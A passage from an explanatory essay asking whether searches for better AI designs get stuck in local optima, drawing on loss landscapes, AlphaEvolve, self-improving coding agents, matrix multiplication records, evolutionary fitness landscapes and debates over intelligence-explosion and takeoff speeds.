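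The landscape is very different at the edge, where steps become too long and training diverges. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this border for tiny networks. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) describes his set-up as a network with 16 hidden units and 272 parameters, trained on 272 random examples. He trained it on a fine grid of settings, such as one step size for each layer, and marked which combinations converged. The border kept showing new detail as he magnified it by a factor of more than ten billion. Its fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, where a smooth curve has dimension 1 and a border that fills an area has dimension 2. Close to such a border, training can converge with one step size and diverge with another that matches it to many decimal places.

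Gradient descent repeatedly applies one function to the weights, much as fractals like the Mandelbrot set come from repeatedly applying one function to a number. Fractal borders can appear even without a neural network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added a cosine ripple to simple losses and found fractal borders once the ripple was strong enough to make the losses non-convex.

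The two findings are compatible because the valley of good settings can be simple overall even if its edge is jagged at every scale. The jaggedness only hinders a search that works so close to the edge that the result at one setting doesn't help predict the results at neighbouring ones.

### Editing programs

Programs often still pass their tests after a random change to their code, even though one wrong character can stop a program from running. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues made random changes to the code of 22 programs, and more than 30% of the changes left a program passing all its tests. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same conclusion with a different tool and programming language.

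Programs therefore lie on large plateaus of equal score. If 30% of random edits are harmless, the chance that ten in a row are harmless is about 1 in 170,000. A search that runs the tests after each edit and undoes the failures needs only about 33 attempts to make ten harmless edits, so it can move far from the original program. According to the Java study, Schulte's group later found that several harmless edits can together make a program pass a test it used to fail. But "harmless" only means that the edit didn't make the program fail the tests, and random edits rarely produce useful new code.

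A language model can propose edits that a programmer might make. This changes the rule for which programs count as neighbours, and with it the landscape. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program, and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score.
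2. The system picks some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes changes to them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
5. The best correct ones enter the database, and the process returns to step 2.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways to keep the search from getting stuck. The system can divide its programs into "islands" that evolve separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, which keeps the best program of each type, so a short program can survive even if a longer one scores higher.

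*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports new constructions from this process. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems, so more than one search can find good solutions to those five.

However, some of the landscape's smoothness comes from the user. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that scientists worked for many months to discover the constraints and scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. The successes are therefore partly due to people building a landscape the system could climb.

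### Does it pay to keep the weaker variants?

If a design landscape has bad local optima, a search that always builds on its best design should fall behind one that also builds on worse ones. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for coding agents, which are programs that let a language model edit files and run commands. The language model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites the code around it.

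The search starts with one simple agent in an archive. At each step it chooses a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance of being chosen. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code. The system tests this child on ten tasks to see whether it can still edit code, and tests promising children on more. Any child that passes the first test joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

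After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, compared with 20% at the start. Zhang and colleagues also ran three restricted versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system with archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
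| Keeps the archive, but the starting agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The second row gives the relevant comparison. The third version also drops the archive, but it follows bad changes as readily as good ones, so its failure is weak evidence about local optima. In the second version, building on the best agent nearly doubled the SWE-bench score, so the starting agent was not close to a local optimum, but the search ended about ten points below the version with an archive. Two ancestors of that version's final agent scored worse than their own parents, and a strict hill climber would have discarded both.

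This is some of the most direct evidence for local optima in the design of AI agents, but it isn't strong. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the eight-point gap is only four tasks out of 50. Three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap, unless the greedy version varies much more from run to run. Noise could also create false peaks, as it did among White and colleagues' architectures. The score of an agent that solves 40% of 60 tasks has a standard error of about six points, so a search that always builds on the top scorer can easily spend many steps on an agent that was just lucky. An archive protects against that even if the true landscape has no local optima.

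*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Under this measure, an agent that scores badly but has good descendants is no longer at a low point in the landscape. *Hyperagents* (2026) instead changes how the search generates new candidates, by letting agents alter the procedure that turns logs into proposals. In the original system, people wrote that procedure and the agents couldn't change it.

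### Matrix multiplication: forty years near 2.37

The history of an algorithm can show whether human researchers get stuck, but only if we know the best possible result. For the multiplication of large matrices, we know it from a proof that OpenAI released in November 2026.

The schoolbook method multiplies two n × n matrices with n³ multiplications, which is eight for 2 × 2 matrices. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), Volker Strassen reportedly set out in 1969 to prove that eight were necessary, but found a way to do it with seven. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight, and the total grows like n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method's growth rate can approach. It can't be below 2, because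 the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

By 1987 the upper bound was about 2.376, and by 2024 it had fallen by less than 0.005, to 2.371339. François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine that the improvements after 1987 were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain" (*New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal*, 2024).

Nearly all this work used one approach, which *A Refined Laser Method and Faster Matrix Multiplication* describes in two parts: finding an intermediate calculation that takes little computation, then showing that many matrix products can be extracted from it. The records relied on an intermediate calculation that Coppersmith and Winograd had introduced, and on increasingly refined versions of the laser method, which extracts the products.

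The online problem list entry *Matrix Multiplication* cites a 2015 proof by Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall that the existing analysis of this approach could not bring the exponent below 2.3725. Later refinements got slightly below that figure, but the same proof ruled out anything below about 2.3078 for a broad class of generalisations. Researchers kept working on the problem despite these limits. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper that applied AlphaEvolve to the exponent. In October, *A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (2026) reached 2.37115924, about 0.00002 below the previous record for this approach.

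By then OpenAI's AI-generated proofs had already gone much further, to 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. They started from polynomial multiplication. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains why this is a good place to start. Polynomials with a and b coefficients can be multiplied using a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of the ab that seem necessary, because the values of the product at that many points determine it. The simplest case, a single number times a polynomial, is also a very simple matrix product. The new idea was a way to pack several polynomial products into fewer, larger ones.

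Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, rebuilt the proof as an explicit algorithm. His packing uses c polynomial multiplications to obtain c + 2 results, at the cost of slightly longer polynomials. Repeating it often enough gives exponents as close as we like to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

| c | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.000 |
| 5 | 2.495 |
| 9 | 2.380 |
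| 10 | 2.367 |
| 100 | 2.261 |
| 1,000 | 2.251 |

The last steps are easy, since anyone who has the construction only needs to increase c. But for c below 10 the result is worse than the old record, and for c = 2 it is no better than the schoolbook method. Someone who tried small cases first could reasonably have given up. In the terms of the earlier sections, the path to a better minimum started at a higher loss than the old record.

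Amanov and colleagues proved that the ingredients of the new proof can't give an exponent below 9/4. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that no other method can either. Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof shows that any algorithm that beat 9/4 could repeatedly compress certain networks below their smallest possible size. OpenAI formalised the value of the exponent in the proof checker Lean.

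Maier suggests that decades of methods stalled near 2.37 because the true exponent isn't 2. That can only be part of the reason, because the methods stalled 0.12 above the true value, and many variants of the old approach could never have gone below 2.3078, which is also above it. For decades the field behaved much like a search in a bad local minimum. It had covered 84% of the distance from the schoolbook exponent of 3 to the true value and was improving in the fifth decimal place.

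The comparison has limits. "Local minimum" is only a metaphor here, because nobody has defined which proofs are neighbours. Researchers also knew their approach was limited and looked for others without success, so the hard part was finding a new starting point. The loss was also theoretical. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic" because its constants are too large for it to be of practical use.

### Many small gains or a few large ones?

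Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Their estimates imply that better methods reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If this reduction came from hundreds of small improvements, the landscape of methods would look like a long slope, whereas a few large jumps would look more like escapes from local optima.

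In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer. Most of the improvements had each contributed less than a factor of two. The separate gains, including the gain from switching from the older LSTM architecture, multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was only 7.9, so some of the improvements evidently overlapped.

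Gundlach and colleagues then trained both architectures at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at one level of loss to 29 at a lower one. Extrapolated to about 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, the 2023 level of the general trend among notable models, their figures account for a total gain of 3,360:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
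| A better balance between model size and amount of training text | 3.7 |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total. A single jump can also look like steady progress. The efficiency of a series of ever larger modern transformers, measured against an LSTM, appears to grow by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything new, because their advantage over the LSTM grows with the computing budget. The same series shows no growth when the baseline is an ordinary transformer.

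The height of this landscape therefore depends on the scale of the experiments. A method that looks unimpressive in small experiments can be far better in large ones, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might even harm performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. A search that relies on small experiments could miss these methods.

Critics dispute how far these results go:

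- The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the trend may not hold over the roughly five factors of ten that the extrapolation covers. Ho and colleagues had found little sign in their own data that the benefit of new methods grows with scale.
- The experiments cover few methods. A forum reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, counts six tested innovations out of more than 40. Many small gains could be missing, and Gundlach and colleagues' own total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.
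- They leave out data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits better training data with most of the gain. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and also found that data mattered more, though they call it naive to conclude that work on models was unimportant. Better data could come from many small steps.
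- The direction of research may explain the pattern. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found methods that favour large scale because they were scaling up. With fixed budgets, they might have found other methods.

The dispute matters for arguments about an intelligence explosion, but the LSTM example is the most useful part for the question of traps. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which many variations on the LSTM brought little benefit, although a much better architecture existed elsewhere in the search space at about the same time. We would expect this pattern if the LSTM were a local optimum.

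But researchers reached the transformer in steps. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it built on years of work on recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, and on attention, which lets a network draw directly on any part of its input. Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, which improved translation, and only later removed the recurrent part. If each step was an improvement, a series of improvements could always have led from the LSTM to the transformer, and the researchers who adjusted the LSTM's internal parts were changing the wrong things.

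## Biological evolution: measured fitness landscapes and the evolution of the brain

Each design on the way from the LSTM to the transformer had to work well enough for researchers to keep it. Natural selection works under a stricter form of this constraint. Mutations arise at random, and those that help their carriers reproduce tend to spread. A harmful mutation rarely spreads, even if it would be useful later. Evolution still produced the human brain, so studying its fitness landscapes may show what a search by small steps can find.

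Sewall Wright, the geneticist who introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, expected it to have many peaks. As Krug and Oros (2023) recount in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, he worried that selection would carry a species to the nearest peak and that valleys would cut it off from higher ones. Ronald Fisher had suggested in a 1931 letter that true peaks should be rare in a space with so many dimensions, because most flat points are saddles. Machine learning researchers made the same argument about loss landscapes more than eighty years later.

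### How many peaks?

A genotype is a peak if it is fitter than every genotype one mutation away. If a genotype has N sites with two possible states each, there are 2^N genotypes, each with N neighbours. In the most rugged case, the fitness of every genotype is an independent random number. Each genotype then has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being fitter than all its neighbours, as with the randomly scored architectures in the previous section, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1). For N = 20, this is 1,048,576/21, or about 49,932.

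Pahujani and Krug (2025) note in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes* that this formula more or less settles the dispute. As N grows, the share of genotypes that are peaks shrinks towards zero, as Fisher expected, but the number of peaks grows exponentially, as Wright expected.

The share of genotypes that are local optima shrinks far more slowly than the 2^−N from the section on random functions, which for N = 20 would be about one genotype in a million. That figure assumes that a genotype's comparisons with its 20 neighbours are independent, but its own fitness affects all of them. A genotype fitter than 95% of all genotypes has a 36% chance of beating all its neighbours, while one of median fitness has a chance of about one in a million. The chance of being an optimum depends on height in a Gaussian field too.

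Stuart Kauffman's NK model accounts for the fact that a single mutation doesn't replace an organism's fitness with an unrelated number. Each of N genes contributes an amount that depends on its own state and the states of K other genes. The model picks this amount at random for every combination of those states, and the organism's fitness is the sum of the contributions. With K = 0, selection can improve each gene separately, so there is one peak. With K = N − 1, every mutation changes every gene's contribution, so the landscape is fully random again.

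The number of peaks in between is easiest to calculate if the genes form separate blocks of K + 1 that interact only within the block. A genotype is then a peak if every block is at a peak of its own, so the expected number is (2^(K+1)/(K + 2))^(N/(K+1)). For 20 genes, this gives:

| K | Expected number of peaks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 3 | 336 |
| 9 | 8,666 |
| 19 | 49,932 |

A landscape with fewer peaks isn't always easier to climb. In *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017) showed that for many arrangements with a fixed K, the chance that an uphill path crosses the whole landscape falls exponentially as N grows. With separate blocks, such a path needs an uphill route through every block. If each block has a 90% chance of having one, the chance that 100 blocks all do is about 0.003%. On the fully random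 landscape, by contrast, long uphill paths usually exist if the end is much fitter than the start.

In *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model*, Chen and Tang (2025) proved that when K is a fixed fraction of N, there are exponentially many nearly optimal genotypes that differ from one another at about half their sites. Close enough to the maximum, no path of small changes connects these genotypes without dropping to lower fitness. A path that stays above a given lower level of fitness does exist if K is a small enough fraction of N. By contrast, researchers could often connect the solutions of image classifiers by paths of low loss.

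### Routes around valleys

Extra dimensions can open a way around a valley. Suppose the genotype 00 has fitness 1, the single mutants 10 and 01 have fitness 0.5, and the double mutant 11 has fitness 2. Selection cannot get from 00 to 11. Now add a third site whose mutation is helpful and makes the other two mutations helpful as well:

000 (1.0) → 001 (1.2) → 101 (1.4) → 111 (1.6) → 110 (2.0).

The last step reverses the third mutation, which is no longer needed. Biologists call such a route an extra-dimensional bypass.

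The saddle-point argument relies on the same idea, that each new direction is another possible way out. But adding dimensions also adds places to get stuck. On the fully random landscape, going from 20 sites to 21 reduces the share of genotypes that are peaks from 1/21 to 1/22, but raises the number of peaks from about 50,000 to 95,000.

An uphill path to the highest peak is also more likely to exist when each site can take more states. Krug and Oros give the probability for random landscapes with long genotypes, starting from a genotype that differs from the peak at every site. It is 12% with two states per site and 49% with four, the number of letters in DNA.

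A population may still not take such a path. According to *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*, the length of an uphill walk on a random landscape grows only as log₂ N, where N is the number of sites, because each step roughly halves the number of fitter genotypes. With 20 sites, a walk therefore gets stuck after a few steps. Srivastava and colleagues describe partly random landscapes on which extra states created more uphill paths to the highest peak but even more to other peaks, so a smaller share of the paths led to the highest one.

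### Measured landscapes

For most of the last century, biologists could only study models like these. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured a real landscape almost completely in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*. They edited nine DNA letters of a gene in the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that encodes an enzyme blocked by the antibiotic trimethoprim. Nine letters allow 4⁹ = 262,144 variants, and they measured 261,382 of them by growing the bacteria together in the antibiotic and counting each variant before and after.

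Only about 7% of the variants produced a working enzyme. The connected landscape they analysed had 514 peaks, while Krug and Oros calculate about 644 for a random landscape of the same kind. Of the 514 peaks, 408 were less fit than the original gene. Only 74 were high, with at least a hundred times the original resistance to the drug.

Papkou and colleagues then simulated a million uphill walks from random variants, and 76.5% of them reached a high peak. In more realistic simulations of whole populations, 73.1% did. A search can therefore succeed even in a landscape with many peaks.

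The walks succeeded because far more variants could reach the high peaks than the low ones. A typical low peak could be reached from 28 variants, and a typical high peak from more than 93,000. All the high peaks have one of two similar amino acids at a key position in the enzyme, and most of the successful walks acquired one of these first. Bypasses were not the main reason for the success, since populations rarely needed long detours. The shortest uphill paths to high peaks averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 for the shortest paths of any kind.

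Other landscapes are harder to climb. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026), in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, studied short stretches of DNA where proteins bind to switch genes on or off. Each of the three landscapes had more than 2,000 peaks, and only 10% to 15% of simulated walks reached a high one. That share was still almost three times what it was when they shuffled the measurements at random.

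The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because Westmann and colleagues counted a peak as high only if it beat a natural binding site that already worked well. For two of the proteins, that site reached at least 95% of the strongest regulation measured. For the third it reached only 71%, yet just 10% of walks did better, so the strict standard can't be the whole explanation. They also had reliable data for only half to two-thirds of the variants, and an ordinary variant can look like a peak if a better neighbour is missing from the data.

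Randomness helped populations reach high peaks on these landscapes. Among simulated populations of only 100 individuals, where chance can spread slightly harmful mutations, 18% to 21% reached a high peak.

Evolution can also be slow without getting stuck, as learning is at the parity saddle. Srivastava and colleagues describe artificial landscapes, constructed by Kaznatcheev, with a single peak and extremely long uphill paths. On one with 120 sites, a population that adopted a new mutation every second would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the top. Nobody knows whether such landscapes exist in nature.

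### Did selection for intelligence get harder?

The evidence on how the brain evolved comes from fossils, tools and comparisons with other apes, because studying nine DNA letters in a bacterium can't show this. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses this evidence to argue that selection for intelligence did not face strongly diminishing returns in hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives.

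In Yudkowsky's example, about 3.2 million years separate the early hominid *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each advance had needed ten times as much selection as the last, the second interval should have been much longer than the first. This reasoning assumes that the two advances were similar in size, which is hard to measure. Yudkowsky points to tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes, which seem to have changed at a steady or increasing rate.

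Brain size is also evidence that extra thinking remained useful as human brains evolved. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, so if extra thinking had soon stopped being useful, more efficient brains would have become smaller and saved energy. Instead, they grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

Selection on the brain may have become stronger over time, which could hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that stronger selection could hide them only up to a point. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is now the population size. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes about 875 generations. One with a 0.03% advantage has a 0.06% chance and takes about 87,500 generations,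 or 1.75 million years at 20 years per generation. If improvements had become that small, the brain would hardly have changed in the time available.

Yudkowsky also gives the freely rotating wheel as an example of a design that evolution almost never finds. One of the few that exist is in ATP synthase, a molecule that helps to supply cells with energy. Half a wheel is of little use, so evolution can rarely reach a whole one through a series of improvements. An engineer can imagine the finished design and build it directly. Yudkowsky concludes that building intelligence should be no harder for engineers than it was for evolution, apart from evolution's head start.

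The wheel shows that small improvements can fail to reach a good design. It is weaker evidence that animals are missing a better way to move, since wheels are not much use on rough ground. The conclusion about engineers also depends on their foresight. Gradient descent has no foresight, so it too would miss a design whose early stages raised the loss.

### What one successful lineage can show

Even if the returns didn't diminish, this describes only the path that hominids took. Their steady progress shows that they weren't stuck during those few million years, but we can't tell from it how many other lineages were.

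Yudkowsky argues that if returns were diminishing, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, and none has. But a fitness landscape with local peaks could produce the same result. If the ancestors of chimpanzees were on a local peak, where the benefit of a slightly larger brain didn't make up for the extra energy it used, they would have stayed there while hominids kept climbing.

The search also had to succeed for anyone to be studying it. If intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that it had evolved there. The existence of humans is therefore poor evidence that evolution was likely to produce them.

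This selection effect can also hide which steps were difficult. Yudkowsky, drawing on work by Hanson and by Shulman and Bostrom, imagines people who each have five hours to open five locks. Each lock takes either ten or a hundred hours on average, so almost everyone fails. If a lock is equally likely to open at any moment, the few who succeed will have spent about 50 minutes on average on each lock, whether it was a ten-hour or a hundred-hour one.

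Under the same model, the most improbable steps probably came before hominids. If evolution had to complete five such steps within 5 billion years and succeeded, the chance that a given step took less than 5 million years is about 1 in 200. Hominid evolution since *Australopithecus* took about that long, so Yudkowsky concludes that it probably contained no such step. The origins of self-replicating molecules and multicellular life are more plausible candidates.

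Apart from that reasoning about rare events, the choice of lineage introduces a simpler bias. People study hominids because hominids became intelligent, so measuring progress only along their path is like judging a loss landscape from the most successful training run.

Finally, selection favours fitness, and intelligence matters only as far as it affects fitness. Krug and Oros describe a case in which the choice of measure was crucial. Fifteen mutations separate the spike protein of the original coronavirus from that of the Omicron BA.1 variant, and they could have occurred in about 1.3 trillion orders. In none of these orders does the protein's binding to human cells improve at every step. Pahujani and Krug report the researchers' explanation that Omicron spread because it evaded the immune system. A path on which binding sometimes weakened could therefore still have increased fitness at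 every step.

The reverse could have happened with the brain. Yudkowsky acknowledges that if hominids preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in fitness. Brains would then have kept improving even if each improvement added little to their abilities. Competition also changes the fitness landscape. When everyone else becomes cleverer, an individual who was clever enough before no longer is, so a former peak can become a slope. Hominids could therefore have kept climbing for millions of years, even if a fixed landscape would have trapped them early on.

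## From loss landscapes to claims about intelligence

Neither gradient descent nor evolution searches for intelligence as such, but people use both as evidence about how far and how fast AI could improve. Written out as premises, the inference from neural networks runs as follows:

1. Training large networks rarely gets stuck.
2. This is because their loss landscapes have few bad local minima.
3. The space of possible intelligent systems is a landscape of the same kind.
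4. Therefore a search that improves intelligent systems step by step won't get stuck either.

The first premise is well supported for networks with the usual designs and starting points. The second is weaker, because training can also succeed by avoiding the bad minima that exist, as Goldblum and colleagues showed in experiments with unusual starting weights.

The third premise is the most doubtful. Nobody has decided which "possible intelligent systems" are neighbours or how to score them, so they don't yet form a landscape. If neighbours are networks with slightly different weights, this premise adds little to the first two. If they are systems that an engineer could turn into one another in a week, evidence about weights has little bearing on that landscape.

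The four meanings of "smooth" show how much the two kinds of search differ:

| Meaning | Training one large network | Looking for a better design |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changes gradually | Roughly, though curvature limits the step size | There is usually no slope |
| No traps | Traps exist, but standard training rarely ends in them | Few traps in some narrow families of designs, unknown elsewhere |
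| Neighbours similar | Usually | Often, except near the edge where training diverges |
| Progress steady | Usually for the total loss, often not for single abilities | Disputed |

The conclusion is about traps among designs, while most of the evidence for it is about traps among weights.

### Learning within a design and finding a new one

The evidence about minima in weight space applies best to scaling up current methods. A larger transformer, trained in the usual way on similar data, will probably not get stuck in a poor minimum. It may well have abilities that smaller ones lack, so scaling alone could bring a good deal of progress.

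Searching for a new design differs from training a network in how the search finds improvements. Suppose only one in a million possible changes would help. Gradient descent computes the slope for every parameter in one pass, so it can find the helpful change immediately. A team testing random changes one at a time, with a training run for each, would need about a million runs. In practice, the team would be stuck as if at a local optimum, even though a helpful change exists. Engineers and language models do much better than random changes, but how much better depends on their judgement, not on the landscape of the weights.

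Large networks also train easily because they have more parameters than they need, which makes good solutions plentiful. Nobody knows whether good designs are plentiful in the same way.

The boundary between the two kinds of search is not sharp, because a network can learn a new procedure in its weights while its design stays fixed. But gradient descent cannot efficiently find some of the procedures a network can represent, and parity is the standard example.

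### No wall, or no surprises

People draw two different conclusions from the idea that the landscape of intelligence is smooth. One is that self-improving AI will not get stuck and will go far beyond human ability. The other is that progress will be gradual enough for people to watch it and respond. The first requires a landscape without traps, and the second requires steady progress. A landscape can have either property without the other. A gentle slope into a poor local minimum allows steady progress but ends in a trap. The parity saddle has a way down, but descent near it could stall for a very long time before the loss suddenly dropped.

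Steady progress can also be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though points a millimetre apart have almost the same height. In Tom Davidson's forecast, which the post discusses, AI goes from 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

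### Could humans be at a local maximum?

The best-known argument that the search for intelligence won't hit a wall comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that a machine better than humans at designing machines could design a still better one, and so on. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considers the objection that humans might be at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like us to more intelligent ones. He thinks this is less likely because intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, and so of paths. Designers can also use what he calls "hill-leaping", which means spotting a promising distant region and going straight there.

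The point about dimensions repeats the saddle-point argument and has the same weakness. Extra dimensions also add local minima, as in the sum of many tilted double wells.

A better reason to doubt that humans are at a maximum is that evolution selected for fitness rather than intelligence. Suppose a brain of size x adds 4√x to fitness through its ability and subtracts x through the energy it uses. Fitness is then 4√x − x, which peaks at x = 4, but ability keeps rising beyond that size. Engineers with more energy available could therefore go further. They also don't have to start from the human brain, so even if it were a true local maximum of intelligence, that would only block people who tried to improve it by small changes.

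Designers do jump from one local optimum to a better one, but someone has to find the promising region. In matrix multiplication, human researchers searched for decades before the jump came through AI-generated proofs, which supports the idea that better designers can jump further.

### A toy model of a search that widens

*An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, by the pseudonymous blogger niplav, simulates a system that can search further as it becomes more intelligent. Each point in the model's space represents an algorithm, and the point's height represents that algorithm's intelligence. At every step the system moves to the highest adjacent point, then searches a cube around itself and moves to the highest point there. The cube grows with the system's intelligence. Outside resources, such as better hardware, also raise that intelligence by 0.1% per step.

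A one-dimensional example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose a system at height h can search h places in each direction. It starts on a peak of height 3, and the next peak, three places away, has height 8. The system finds that peak at once and can then search eight places in each direction. If the second peak were four places away, the system would stay where it was until outside resources extended its reach.

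niplav generated 14 spaces, the largest with about 43 million points, and ran the model once in each. In nine runs, intelligence jumped at least once after the first step. Four of these had one jump, four had two and one had three. In one run, a single jump made the system about 16 times more intelligent.

niplav generated the landscape with an algorithm for drawing artificial mountain ranges, not knowing what the real landscape looks like. Most points in such terrain are mediocre, whereas niplav expects most real algorithms to have no intelligence at all. The model's rules also make it hard to stay trapped. In the smallest space, of 8,193 points, an intelligence of 91 could search the whole space in one step. The model therefore illustrates how a widening search could escape local maxima, but it can't show that a real search would. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the analysis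 much, and hoped to redo it or see it forgotten.

### From traps to rates

Self-improvement can also level off without reaching a local maximum, if the slope keeps getting flatter. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10% gain in intelligence makes possible a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every system is more intelligent than the last, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he finds it plausible that gains in intelligence bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he points to Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only relatively slightly greater than an average person's but led to the computer, while an average person's would have led to nothing important.

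Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. We can't infer from a steep slope at one point how long it continues. The example also concerns Turing's ability as a designer, and many of his contemporaries who may have been more intelligent designed no computers.

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that rapid growth would last:

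- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- One slow component can hold back the rest. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time shrinks to nothing and the remaining tenth stays the same, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster.
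- Energy, capital and the laws of physics impose limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

None of these reasons requires a local maximum, so a proof that the landscape had no traps would not refute any of them. Some are less decisive than they look. The tenfold limit applies to one algorithm, and a new algorithm might not need the slow component. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with a 400-point lead corresponding to odds of about ten to one, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Chalmers himself notes that the argument for an intelligence explosion can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another.

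In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) measure software by its effect on further research, which avoids the problem of scale. An improvement "doubles" software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI researchers. They ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research on a fixed amount of hardware.

In their simplest example, one AI system writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so that the same hardware can run two systems. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and the formula reaches infinity after eight months. In both cases, ideas get harder to find, and there are no traps or jumps.

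The general rule uses a number r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The research group Epoch AI estimated r for the training efficiency of image recognition at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes a month, that range covers very different futures:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | What the formula gives |
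|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Six doublings in the first year |
| 1 | 1 | Twelve doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | Infinity after about 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 0.67 | Infinity after about 3 months |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r, which allows for improvements that the efficiency figures leave out, is between about 1 and 4. They acknowledge that the historical data come from a period of fast-growing computing power, so r could be lower on fixed hardware. It must also eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to what a fixed amount of hardware can do, but they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human level.

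Past values of r also measure only the slope along the path that researchers took. Thorstad makes this complaint about the Turing example. Anyone estimating the returns to matrix multiplication research in 2024 would have found them close to zero, but two years later the exponent fell by more than 0.1.

### Does human evolution show cliffs?

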